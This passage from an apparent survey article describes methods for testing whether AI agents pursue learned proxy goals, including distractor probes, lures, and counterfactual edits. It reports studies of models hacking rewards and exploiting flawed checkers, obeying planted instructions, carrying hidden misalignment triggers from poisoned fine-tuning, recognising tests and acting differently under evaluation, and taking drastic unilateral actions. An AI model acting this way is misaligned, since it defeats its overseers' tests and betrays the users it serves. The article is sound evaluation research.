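A tester must also decide whether reaching the proxy ends the episode. If it does, the agent has to give up the goal to get the proxy; otherwise, it can get both by taking a detour. Detours can therefore reveal attraction that is too weak to make an agent abandon its goal. For example, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes took a detour to pick up the useless key on its way to the goal. For a model that works on a computer, a detour could require extra commands, time or money instead of extra steps.

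### Keys and chests

The Keys and Chests experiment (Langosco et al., 2022) is an early case of an agent pursuing a proxy, spare keys, alongside its goal of opening chests. The researchers describe its learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest the agent learned this partly because keys gave it more frequent signs of progress than chests did.

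The experiment shows why it matters how much reward the agent gives up to pursue the proxy. In training, reward lost only 0.1% of its value for each step of delay, so postponing a chest by 50 steps made it worth about 5% less. The agent could collect spare keys first and lose little reward, so collecting them doesn't prove a strong preference for keys.

Some runs provide stronger evidence because the agent gave up reward to pursue keys it could not collect. The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these icons while chests remained unopened. It had presumably mistaken the icons for keys in the maze, so these runs reflect both confusion about the display and a pull toward keys.

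Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a version with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. They scored each agent on both the proxy and the true goal. When distinguishing levels were rare in training, agents later scored high on the proxy and low on the goal in those levels. An agent that had only lost its skill would have scored low on both. Neither experiment included a neutral object, such as an item the agent could collect but never use.

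### Language models in the safety gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small environments from 2017, into text and gave them to four language models. Several of the environments have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers want.

Whisky Gold is close to a pure distractor probe. The grid contains a flask of whisky that gives a small reward, but drinking it makes the agent's later moves mostly random. All four models scored near the estimated maximum of 45, which suggests that the flask did little harm. A tester can't tell from the scores whether the models avoided it, because drinking also adds reward, and would have to count how often they drank. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.87 while the other three scored between 43.8 and 45.1, so it may sometimes have drunk the whisky and still reached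 the goal.

In Boat Race, an agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the intended direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. In one run, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile and averaged a hidden reward of 12.66. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it acts, completed laps and averaged a hidden reward of 48.42. The prompts described neither the reward nor the task, so a model that failed to complete laps may not have worked out what to do.

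To check this, Çağatan and Zhao told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that unclear instructions were not the main problem, because even with the instruction the model did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without it. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so the ambiguity clearly mattered. Boat Race also gives real reward for the arrow tiles, which makes circling on them reward hacking, so it would have to be changed to test for latent attraction to a proxy.

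Another environment contains a tile, marked I, that may shut the agent down, and the designers want the agent not to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked straight into the tile because, according to its written reasoning, it took the I for an item to collect. It earned a high hidden reward of 41.27 in this environment, which made it appear to be behaving safely. Its mistake looks similar to GPT-OSS-20B's detours for a useless key, and both models may have learned from games that items are worth collecting. Replacing the I with other letters would help show whether the model was drawn to this symbol or would have walked into any unexplained one.

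Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the observed reward. In Boat Race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached about 22 on the observed reward and about 0 on the hidden one, where completing laps would earn about 50. The untrained versions showed no such gap, which they take as evidence that training caused it. Comparing the same model before and after training is the right kind of control, but it is weak here because the untrained models scored near the minimum on everything, and a model that can't do the task has little chance to show a preference.

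### Distractors in a terminal

*No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) tested terminal agents, which are language models that work by typing commands into a computer, on 89 tasks adapted from an existing benchmark. The researchers removed a necessary detail from each user request and put it where the agent was likely to find it, such as a code comment or the output of a command. They also placed a distractor, an instruction to do something harmless that the task did not require, next to this detail.

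They define distraction resistance as the share of runs in which the agent did not carry out the distractor, counting only runs in which it saw the distractor. Otherwise, an agent that never opened the file would look resistant, and the ten models they tested came across the planted text in only 78% to 90% of runs. They also measured how often a model completed a task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it could solve with full instructions.

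Claude Opus 4.7 resisted 94% of distractors, GPT-5.5 27% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%. GPT-5.5 also had the highest completion rate after seeing the cue, at 85%. In many runs, a model carried out both the user's task and the distractor, so a grader that checked only the task would have passed those runs.

Mavali and colleagues varied how closely a distractor matched the task to find out what makes it effective. In one task, the user wants to recover lost changes to a website, and the distractor asks the agent to list the installed software packages in a new file. The least relevant version cites a general policy, the middle version mentions the web project, and the most relevant version presents the list as part of restoring the missing changes. Across the tasks, the resistance of the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.7 fell from 88% to 68% to 50% as the distractors became more relevant. Qwen-3.6-35B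 showed the same trend.

The least relevant distractors work somewhat like a neutral object. MiniMax-M2.7 carried out 12% of them, which shows how readily it obeys instructions unrelated to its task. The rate was 38 percentage points higher for the most relevant distractors. Relevance may not explain the whole increase, since their wording also differs. In the website example, the least relevant distractor is phrased as a company rule and the most relevant one as a polite request.

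With the cue removed and only the distractor left, the two models carried out the distractor 9 to 19 points less often. Text that helps with the task apparently makes an unrelated instruction beside it more credible.

High resistance can come from a loss of ability, as can a low distraction rate on the pop-up screens. A defence called SIC removes instructions by rewriting the text that reaches the agent. With GPT-5.4 mini, it cut the share of runs where the agent carried out the distractor from 65% to 3%, but task completion also fell from 36% to 1% because the defence removed the cues too.

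### Stray instructions and learned proxies

The simpler explanation for why MiniMax-M2.7 wrote the file is that it was following an instruction it had read, so these results don't show that it is drawn to lists of software packages. The effect of relevance fits this explanation, since a model trying to work out what the user wants should take a request more seriously when it resembles the task. So does the models' written reasoning on a database task, where Gemini 3.1 Pro called the distractor a "secondary task" and Claude Opus 4.7 decided to ignore it because it had not come from the user. The models seem to differ in whose instructions they accept, and nothing in the study suggests that they value the outcomes differently.

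One reply to this objection is that obeying any instruction could be a proxy for doing what the user wants. If most instructions in a model's training came from people it was supposed to serve, then doing what the text said usually matched doing what the user wanted, and a stray instruction in a file would separate the two. This is plausible, but Mavali and colleagues didn't examine how their models were trained. Their results could equally come from models that pursue the right goal but misjudge what the user would approve of.

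The key that attracted GPT-OSS-20B is a better candidate for a learned proxy, because nobody told the model to collect it. But Arghal and colleagues explained in the prompt that keys open doors and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it could open one. They also asked for the shortest route, so the detours went against the model's instructions. Still, the explanation may have led the model to treat the key as part of the task. Adding a second object, described in the prompt as decorative, would have helped to distinguish this possibility from attraction to a learned proxy.

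Several changes to a test would help tell obedience from attraction to an outcome.

| Change to the test | Expected result if the agent is obeying an instruction | Expected result if the outcome itself attracts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction but leave the opportunity | The behaviour stops | The behaviour continues |
| Tell the agent that the user wants nothing beyond the task | The behaviour mostly stops | The behaviour continues in some runs |
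| Request an equally relevant action that has no history of reward | The agent complies about as often | The agent complies less often |
| Train two copies, only one of them with the suspected link to reward | Both copies behave alike | Only the copy with the link shows the behaviour, or it shows it much more |

The first change is the cheapest and probably the most informative. If an agent writes the package list only when some text asks for it, the list is not a proxy in its own right. The tester should then investigate the agent's habit of obeying, for example by showing it the same request as a quotation or as an entry in an old log. Training two copies gives the clearest evidence about where a behaviour came from, but it is expensive for large models, and outsiders can't do it without the original training data.

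These tests should also vary how much the agent gives up by taking the extra action. The distractors in the terminal study never interfered with the main task, so a model could carry them out and lose almost nothing. If the extra action used up time or money that the task needed, the tester could measure how much the agent would sacrifice for it. An agent that drops the action as soon as it threatens the task is at most weakly drawn to it. If the agent keeps going after learning that the user doesn't want the action, and fails the task as a result, a misunderstanding becomes a much less likely explanation.

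## Off-distribution lures that test the agent in unfamiliar situations

With a lure, the tester changes the whole context to see whether anything in it attracts the agent, often without knowing beforehand which feature might. A lure can therefore expose a proxy that nobody had listed. The results are harder to interpret than those of a distractor probe, in which the tester moves one suspected proxy within a familiar setting, because bad behaviour could come from any of the new features or from confusion.

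### Choosing the unfamiliar context

If a developer suspects that part of the training data rewarded the wrong behavior, the tester can write tasks that resemble that data. Suppose some training examples rewarded programs that passed their checks without working. The tester could then set unrelated tasks in the same style and format, since a habit learned from those examples is most likely to reappear in similar contexts.

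A tester can also combine features that the agent knows well but has seldom met together. In Monster Gridworld, long episodes left shields lying about after the monsters were gone, which rarely happened in short episodes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) combined features systematically to test whether language models would sabotage AI safety research. Each scenario specified the research's purpose and method, whether the work would alter the tested model itself or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. However, two of the models often refused the work, and researchers can learn little from a refusal about what a model would do after accepting.

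Another kind of lure offers an apparent opportunity to pursue the proxy goal. EleutherAI, a research organisation, used 1,200 programming problems, each with a flawed automatic checker and a hint that revealed the flaw. A model could satisfy the checker without solving the problem, and a second, sound checker detected when it had done so. EleutherAI kept only problems that another model, DeepSeek Chat V3, had failed to solve. A model that exploits the flaw may therefore have been unable to pass honestly, in which case the exploit doesn't meet the working definition of a latent pull. A test for latent pull would need to include problems that the agent can solve.

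In simulated worlds, testers can generate unfamiliar situations automatically by searching for high-regret levels. Testers should also give any lure, whatever its source, to a comparison agent without the suspect training, in case the context itself causes the misbehaviour.

### Poisonous recipes and insecure code

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. When researchers fine-tune a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, the model sometimes begins to behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Proposed remedies include mixing the bad data with harmless data, or training on harmless data afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such remedies remove the bad behaviour or only hide it from ordinary tests.

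In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Between 10% and 30% of the recipes were for fish or seafood and contained something poisonous, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. They then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to recipes. Each question had an ordinary version and a version about fishing or the sea, and they sampled 100 answers to each.

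With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time when asked to choose guests for a seafood dinner party. It was as accurate as the original model on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. GPT-4.1, however, gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

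A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The lure was a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as Python text. The questions stayed the same and were not about programming.

| Model and training | Lure | Misaligned answers without the lure | Misaligned answers with the lure |
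|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | Questions about fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Coding-style system prompt | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Coding-style system prompt | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Coding-style system prompt | About a tenth of the rate with the lure | 0.41% |
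| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Questions framed as class material | Near zero | 7.1% |

The ordinary questions were almost useless for detecting how much bad data a model was trained on. Even with 90% insecure code in the training mix, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% on them, compared with 25.0% with the coding prompt. GPT-4.1 reached 43.3% with the prompt. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised GPT-4o's rate, though less than code templates did, so a lure can work without exactly copying the training data.

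Training on harmless data afterwards reduced misalignment much more than mixing did, but a rate of 0.41% remained, mainly from two of the eight questions. If all of it came from those two, the rate on them was about 1.6%, and a tester who had asked only the other six would have found nothing. Results for individual questions were also erratic in the mixing experiment, where misalignment on some questions peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. A lure should therefore come in many versions.

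As a control, the teaching experiment applied the same class-material framing to GPT-4.1 models trained on *secure* code. Their rate of misaligned answers stayed near zero, so the framing alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with this lure, so the same data can leave a clear conditional effect in one model and almost none in another.

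### Triggers that are hard to guess

A tester who had seen the recipes would easily think of fishing as a lure. Dubiński and colleagues also found triggers that a tester would probably never think of. They were studying inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples to make the bad behaviour look requested. The aim is to keep the model from showing that behaviour when the instruction is absent.

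The training data mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and those 90 all used an unusual format. When later prompted in this format, models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers inoculated ten copies of GPT-4.1 by training them with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the behaviour almost disappeared when the instruction was absent and rose to nearly 100% when it was restored.

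Other instructions also triggered the persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced it in up to 90% of answers from some copies and in none from others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered it at substantial rates. All these tests kept the unusual answer format, so the trigger was a combination of the format and a few familiar words.

A tester who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to find such a combination, and trying every phrase is impractical. Dubiński and colleagues suggest broader default tests or automated tools such as SURF. Developers, unlike outside testers, can search their own data for suspect examples and build lures from them.

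The experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and did not test full reinforcement learning. Conditional misalignment may be weaker under other training methods. In another inoculation experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time when given its training instruction again, but only 3.1% after training on examples that included written reasoning.

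### Broad misalignment and a pull toward one proxy

Like an agent with a latent attraction to a proxy goal, the recipe model passes ordinary tests and misbehaves in situations connected with its training. But its misbehaviour has no single target. When a trigger is present, models of this kind give harmful advice, endorse extreme views and deceive users on many subjects. The fishing trip triggers the bad answer, but the model isn't trying to obtain the trip. The models were also never given a choice between a proxy and a goal, so the experiments can't show what a model would give up for a proxy.

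An agent drawn to a particular proxy, such as a grader's approval, should tend to make choices that bring more of it across many unfamiliar contexts, even at the expense of the task. To check for this, the tester could run a distractor probe inside the context that triggers the misbehaviour.

The recipe and code results are still relevant because they show how a disposition can become tied to a context. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit its training data partly by changing its behaviour in all contexts and partly by learning habits for particular ones, and that the remedies mostly suppress the general change. The same could happen with an attraction to one proxy goal. But the 8.7% and 22.3% are rates of bad answers from models with a known defect, so they don't indicate how often lures would reveal such an attraction in agents that have it.

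### Estimating behaviour that rarely appears

Even a well-chosen lure may bring out the behaviour only once in many thousands of runs. Repeated runs in which the behaviour never appears can put an upper limit on its frequency, but a low limit requires a great many runs. Importance sampling may reduce the number needed. The tester draws samples from a different distribution that makes the behaviour more common, then reweights them to correct for the change.

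EleutherAI applied the idea to exploits of the flawed checkers. Its method, reasoning interpolation, starts with a copy of the model, which the researchers fine-tune on exploitative solutions without any written reasoning. When this "donor" then writes reasoning before its answer, the reasoning often leads toward an exploit while still resembling the original model's style. The researchers give the first few words of that reasoning to the original model, let it continue, and record whether it exploits the checker. For one problem, the estimated exploit rate from $m$ runs is

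$$\hat p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is the borrowed opening, $E_i$ is 1 if the run ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, $p(y_i)$ is the probability that the original model would write the opening itself, and $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the donor would.

In an invented example, a certain kind of opening leads to an exploit half the time. The original model writes this kind of opening once in 100,000 runs, and the donor writes it once in 10. Among 1,000 openings from the donor, about 100 are of this kind, and 50 of those lead to exploits. Each exploit is weighted by 1/10,000 because the original model is 10,000 times less likely than the donor to write the opening. The estimate is therefore 0.005 divided by 1,000, or one exploit in 200,000 runs. Direct sampling would take about 200,000 runs to produce one exploit.

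Now suppose the original model also reaches the exploit once in 10,000 runs through openings that the donor almost never writes. The 1,000 samples will probably miss these openings, which would make the estimate about 21 times too low. The method is still correct on average if the donor can produce every opening that the original model can, but a few very rare samples with enormous weights would have to supply most of the total.

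EleutherAI compared its estimates with direct counts at successive points, or checkpoints, while it trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples of other exploits.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.0\times10^{-9}$ | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ |
| 6 | $5.0\times10^{-5}$ | $3.0\times10^{-3}$ |
| 15 | $5.0\times10^{-8}$ | $4.5\times10^{-3}$ |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
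| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Even after exploits had become common, the method was still noisy enough to produce an impossible probability of 1.4 at checkpoint 76.

The model's own reasoning helps explain the early failures. Of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15, 62.5% followed reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had mostly stumbled on these exploits through ordinary reasoning, while the donor's openings led toward an exploit from the start. A very low estimate therefore does not guarantee that the behaviour is rare.

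The trend in the estimates was more useful. Over the first few checkpoints, it perfectly separated the six cases in which the exploit rate later passed 10% from ten in which it did not. However, eight of those ten came from models that had received no training on exploits, which made them easy to tell apart. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, the ability to fine-tune the model and access to its probabilities, so outside testers can seldom use it on a closed model.

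### How often language models recognise a test

An unfamiliar scenario can also look artificial. A model's ability to recognise that it is in a test is called evaluation awareness. Researchers measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test unprompted, which gives a lower bound, or by asking it to classify transcripts, which gives something closer to an upper bound.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each closed-model family, the newest model did best. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported scores of up to 0.83 across nine models. The two results are only roughly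 comparable because they come from different transcripts, and the model that wrote a transcript considerably affects how test-like it looks.

Models can recognise almost all conventional tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave GPT-5.2 transcripts from several groups of tests, and it classified 98.9% to 100% of each group as tests. It also misclassified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often ones in which users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. In tests for scheming, the model mentioned unprompted that it was in an evaluation 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use. In tests for reward hacking, it did so only 1.2% of the time, although it recognised all of those transcripts as tests when asked.

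A fall in unprompted mentions of being tested therefore doesn't show that models recognize tests less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute measurements in which recognition when asked rose from 12.5% in Claude Opus 4.5 to 45.5% in Opus 4.6, while unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anthropic reports that its later model Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of tests and does not always express it. In Sonnet 5, by contrast, Anthropic found that expressed awareness was significantly higher than in earlier models.

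### What recognition does to the results

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes two suspicions that can bias a test's results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if they had real consequences, which inflates the measured rate of misbehaviour, while one that thinks its alignment is being tested may behave unusually well, which lowers the rate. Most of the models studied wondered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulations, but they often treated the same services as real elsewhere in the run. One remark about simulation therefore doesn't establish what a model believed throughout.

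Evidence is mixed on how much awareness of being evaluated changes a model's behavior. OpenAI says that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Donnelly and colleagues describe experiments in which adding thoughts about evaluation to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions. They also cite work on open models where similar changes had little or no effect on the answers. The effect probably depends on both the model and the scenario, so a tester can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

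Developers sometimes decide that a result is too doubtful to publish. Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could commit blackmail or attempt murder, because the model had often said that it was in a test (Anthropic's report, quoted in Willison, 2025). The scenarios were many variants of three basic ones, and Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the tests in which it did not say so.

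A model may also misbehave because it thinks researchers want to see misbehaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues this and reports that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic seem better at detecting signs of a test. If a given model misbehaves to please researchers, a lure could reveal an attraction to approval while giving a false alarm about the particular misbehaviour the tester was looking for.

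### Making scenarios more realistic

The simplest way to check whether scenarios are realistic is to ask people. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people rated 100 test scenarios at an average of 4.10 out of 5 on a combined measure of realism. But a scenario that seems plausible to people may still contain signs of a test that a model recognises, so testers also use models as judges.

Souly and colleagues separate signs of a test that come from the environment, such as a fake-looking tool response, from those that come from the task itself. They built an imitation of the coding assistant Claude Code and ran it on ordinary tasks taken from real use. When models had to pick the test from a pair of transcripts, the best was right only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable in the same imitation environment, which suggests the tasks were the cause. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned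 the possibility of a test unprompted in 36.3% of these scenarios when it could reason first, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

Better simulation can't remove suspicion caused by the task itself. But if a model will meet equally strange tasks in real use, it will presumably be suspicious there too, so the test remains reasonably representative. The problem is greater when the lure's task would never occur outside a test.

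Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make the whole interaction more convincing. One language model plays the user and simulates the environment for the model under test. It drafts several versions of each step, a copy of the tested model criticises whatever looks unlike real use, and the first model revises the drafts. The copy then picks the most realistic one. Separately, for coding tasks, they ran the tested model inside real coding software so that its instructions and tools matched actual use.

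Repeated criticism increased how often the models judged a test transcript to be more realistic than a real one, from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Both models could still identify most of the tests, since a rate of 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart.

Greater realism also changed the kind of misbehaviour the tests elicited. The score for worrying behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the original scenarios stated the harm openly, but it more often went along when the harm was hidden in routine work. GPT-5.5's original score came largely from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios that combined clear wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to contact. The realistic versions removed that lure, so the lower score doesn't show that GPT-5.5 had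 been performing for the testers. A tester should check that each revised scenario still contains the opportunity it was meant to offer.

Replaying real conversations reduces how much has to be simulated. Williams and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Work that relies on tools is harder to replay because files and online services may have changed. The researchers gave a tool simulator the original conversation, the matching version of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With this information and access, another model could no longer reliably tell the simulator's output from real tool output.

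A random sample of past conversations will contain few of the rare contexts that make good lures. OpenAI therefore regards targeted tests as better for rare but severe risks, and replaying past conversations as better for problems likely in everyday use. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a method named LURE that combines the two by replaying a real agent session and adding a test request at the end. The added request can still look out of place, but everything before it comes from real use.

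## Counterfactual edits that change one feature at a time

Unlike a lure, a counterfactual edit can show which feature caused a change in behaviour, provided the tester can rule out chance and the edit's side effects.

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent in the Atari version follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained agents placed their own paddle by watching the opponent's. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the agents did no better than random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a decision, had not shown this reliance on the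 opponent because they marked the ball as well as both paddles.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed Pong so that the opponent stayed visible but its paddle froze whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This should make the game easier. A Pong score is points won minus points lost, and ranges from −21 to 21. The score fell from 19 to −15 for an agent trained with the DQN algorithm, and from 18 to −15 for one trained with PPO. For an agent trained with IMPALA, it fell only from 9 to 6.

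These edits show that the opponent's paddle influences the agents, but not that the agents pursue it. They probably use it to infer where the ball is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar distinction between shortcut policies, which reach decisions in an unreliable way, and shortcut reward functions, which represent the wrong goal. To detect latent attraction to the proxy, the tester has to move the goal and the proxy separately and record where the agent goes.

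### Building matched pairs

To make a matched pair, the tester copies a situation, changes one feature of the copy, and runs the agent in both versions from the same starting point with the same random seed. Each situation then serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty between situations matter much less.

In Blüml and colleagues' tests, the game had a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of the new one, so two runs of the same unedited game could end differently. If the seed doesn't control all the randomness, the tester should also run unedited situations twice. An agent that changes its choice in 18 of 100 edited pairs, but also in 15 of 100 unedited pairs, has shown little response to the edit.

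Once two runs diverge, the agent faces different situations in each, and later differences may have little to do with the edited feature. The best comparison is therefore between the agent's first choices of destination. A tester with access to the network can compare its action probabilities or value estimates in the original and edited situations without playing out the episode.

### Moving the goal and the proxy separately

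Suppose an agent was trained in mazes where the cheese always lay on a dish in the same corner. The tester picks a new corner, as far from the agent as the old one, and makes four versions of each maze, one for each way of placing the cheese and the dish in the two corners (a two-by-two factorial design). The invented counts below show how often the agent went first to the new corner in 100 mazes of each version.

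| | Dish in the usual corner | Dish in the new corner |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the usual corner | 3 | 31 |
| Cheese in the new corner | 58 | 97 |

Write $p_{cd}$ for the share of runs that go to the new corner, where $c$ is 1 if the tester moved the cheese and $d$ is 1 if the tester moved the dish. The main effect of a feature is the average change from moving it:

$$E_{\text{cheese}}=\tfrac12\big[(p_{10}-p_{00})+(p_{11}-p_{01})\big]=\tfrac12(0.55+0.66)=0.605,$$

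$$E_{\text{dish}}=\tfrac12\big[(p_{01}-p_{00})+(p_{11}-p_{10})\big]=\tfrac12(0.28+0.39)=0.335.$$

The cheese has the larger effect, but moving the dish changes the destination in about a third of runs. If we treat the four sets of runs as independent, the 95% interval for the dish's effect is roughly 26 to 41 percentage points. The tester would still need to repeat the test with a matched neutral object in place of the dish.

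The interaction measures how much the effect of the dish depends on where the cheese is:

$$I=(p_{11}-p_{10})-(p_{01}-p_{00})=0.39-0.28=0.11.$$

When the cheese and the dish are apart, the agent chooses the dish 42% of the time if the dish is in the usual corner, but only 31% of the time if it is in the new one. This difference is the interaction, and it may mean that the usual corner itself attracts the agent slightly. Its interval runs from about −3 to 25 points, so 100 mazes are too few to be sure. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many mazes.

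The version with both objects in the new corner is also a capability check. The agent went there 97 times, so it can find and reach that corner. If it had stayed in the usual corner in all four versions, the most likely explanations would be that it was attracted to the corner itself or that it couldn't reach the new one.

Factorial designs can vary training conditions too. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) varied three properties of the reward across 600 training runs. They report 31.2% less reward hacking when the reward closely matched the true objective, and a further 7.6% reduction from combining a close match with frequent rewards. They ran the experiment in purpose-built environments, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere.

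### Forcing a feature to a value in critical states

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) introduced an early method that applied the same logic to agents that observe a short list of features, to find those that rely on a misleading correlation. The method first finds critical states, which the agent values more highly than any state it could reach in one step. In each critical state, the method forces one feature to a new value and runs the agent for a few steps.

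An agent might fail in an edited state only because the edit made the task impossible. ReCCoVER therefore also runs policies trained on other subsets of the features. If one of them does much better in the edited state, the task was still solvable, and the method flags the original agent.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this in a taxi game, where they added a passenger description that correlated with the destination. They deliberately trained a policy to use the description and ignore the destination. Their method, ReCCoVER, found 16 critical states and tried an average of 8.81 edits in each. It flagged four states, one for each possible destination, in which the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. A policy that ignored the description handled the same edits well.

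ReCCoVER was also tested on a traffic-game policy trained to copy the car in front and ignore the traffic light. When an edit made that car drive through a red light, the agent followed it. The method flagged this state but not the other critical state, which was one step from the goal. After the policies in both games were retrained to use the right features, the method flagged nothing. But the retrained traffic policy had only one critical state, so its result is based on 15 edits.

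These results show that the method can recover a flaw that researchers planted, but not how often it would find one that arose by accident. Gajcin and Dusparic also chose by hand which feature subsets to compare, four in one game and three in the other. Because the method tests only critical states, it could miss a proxy that draws the agent off course earlier in an episode.

### Editing text with the Evaluator Stress Test

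Researchers can edit a language model's answer in the same way. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) tests whether an automatic judge gives an answer a high score because of its content or its format. The Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions of the answer with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, while keeping the length within 5% of the original. It makes another five that keep the format but paraphrase the answer or extract its key information.

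The format sensitivity $\Delta_{\text{format}}$ is the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions. The content sensitivity $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ is the same difference for the reworded ones. The test combines them into

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}}+\Delta_{\text{content}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Akter and colleagues flag an answer when $G$ exceeds 0.6. One of their examples is a clear, concise summary with a format sensitivity of 0.08 and a content sensitivity of 0.15. Ignoring $\epsilon$, $G$ is 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35, so the summary passes.

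The paper's example of a gamed answer is repetitive text with many headers and bullet points. Its format sensitivity is 0.31 and its content sensitivity is −0.12, so rewording it raised the score. $G$ is then 0.31/0.19, or about 1.63. The paper says $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but that holds only when neither sensitivity is negative.

The test still flags this answer, but the flaw can change the result. If the content sensitivity had been −0.40, the denominator would have been −0.09 and $G$ about −3.4, so the answer would have passed with the same sensitivity to format. Reporting the two sensitivities separately would avoid this problem.

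Another weakness is that the content edits are paraphrases. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a judge that scored only meaning would give it the same score. The content sensitivity would then be near zero, and even a trivial sensitivity to format would push $G$ towards 1. Removing a fact or making it false would better test whether content matters.

### Checking that edits preserve meaning

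Akter and colleagues check every edited text automatically. One language model measures how similar the edited text is to the original, and the score must exceed 0.85. Another estimates whether each text implies the other, with a threshold of 0.7. About 94% of format edits and 92% of content edits passed. People who reviewed a sample of the edited texts judged 87% of them equivalent to the originals.

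The false-positive rate was 6.2% for edits that passed the audits and 18.3% for format edits that failed them. Stricter thresholds lowered the rate for passing edits to 3.1%, but the share of gamed answers that the system caught also fell, from 78.6% to 71.3%.

### What the reported accuracy measures

The paper reports 78.4% precision (the share of flagged cases that were gaming) and 81.7% recall (the share of gaming cases that the system flagged) on 2,156 expert-labelled reinforcement learning episodes. Since 21.3% of the episodes contained gaming, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

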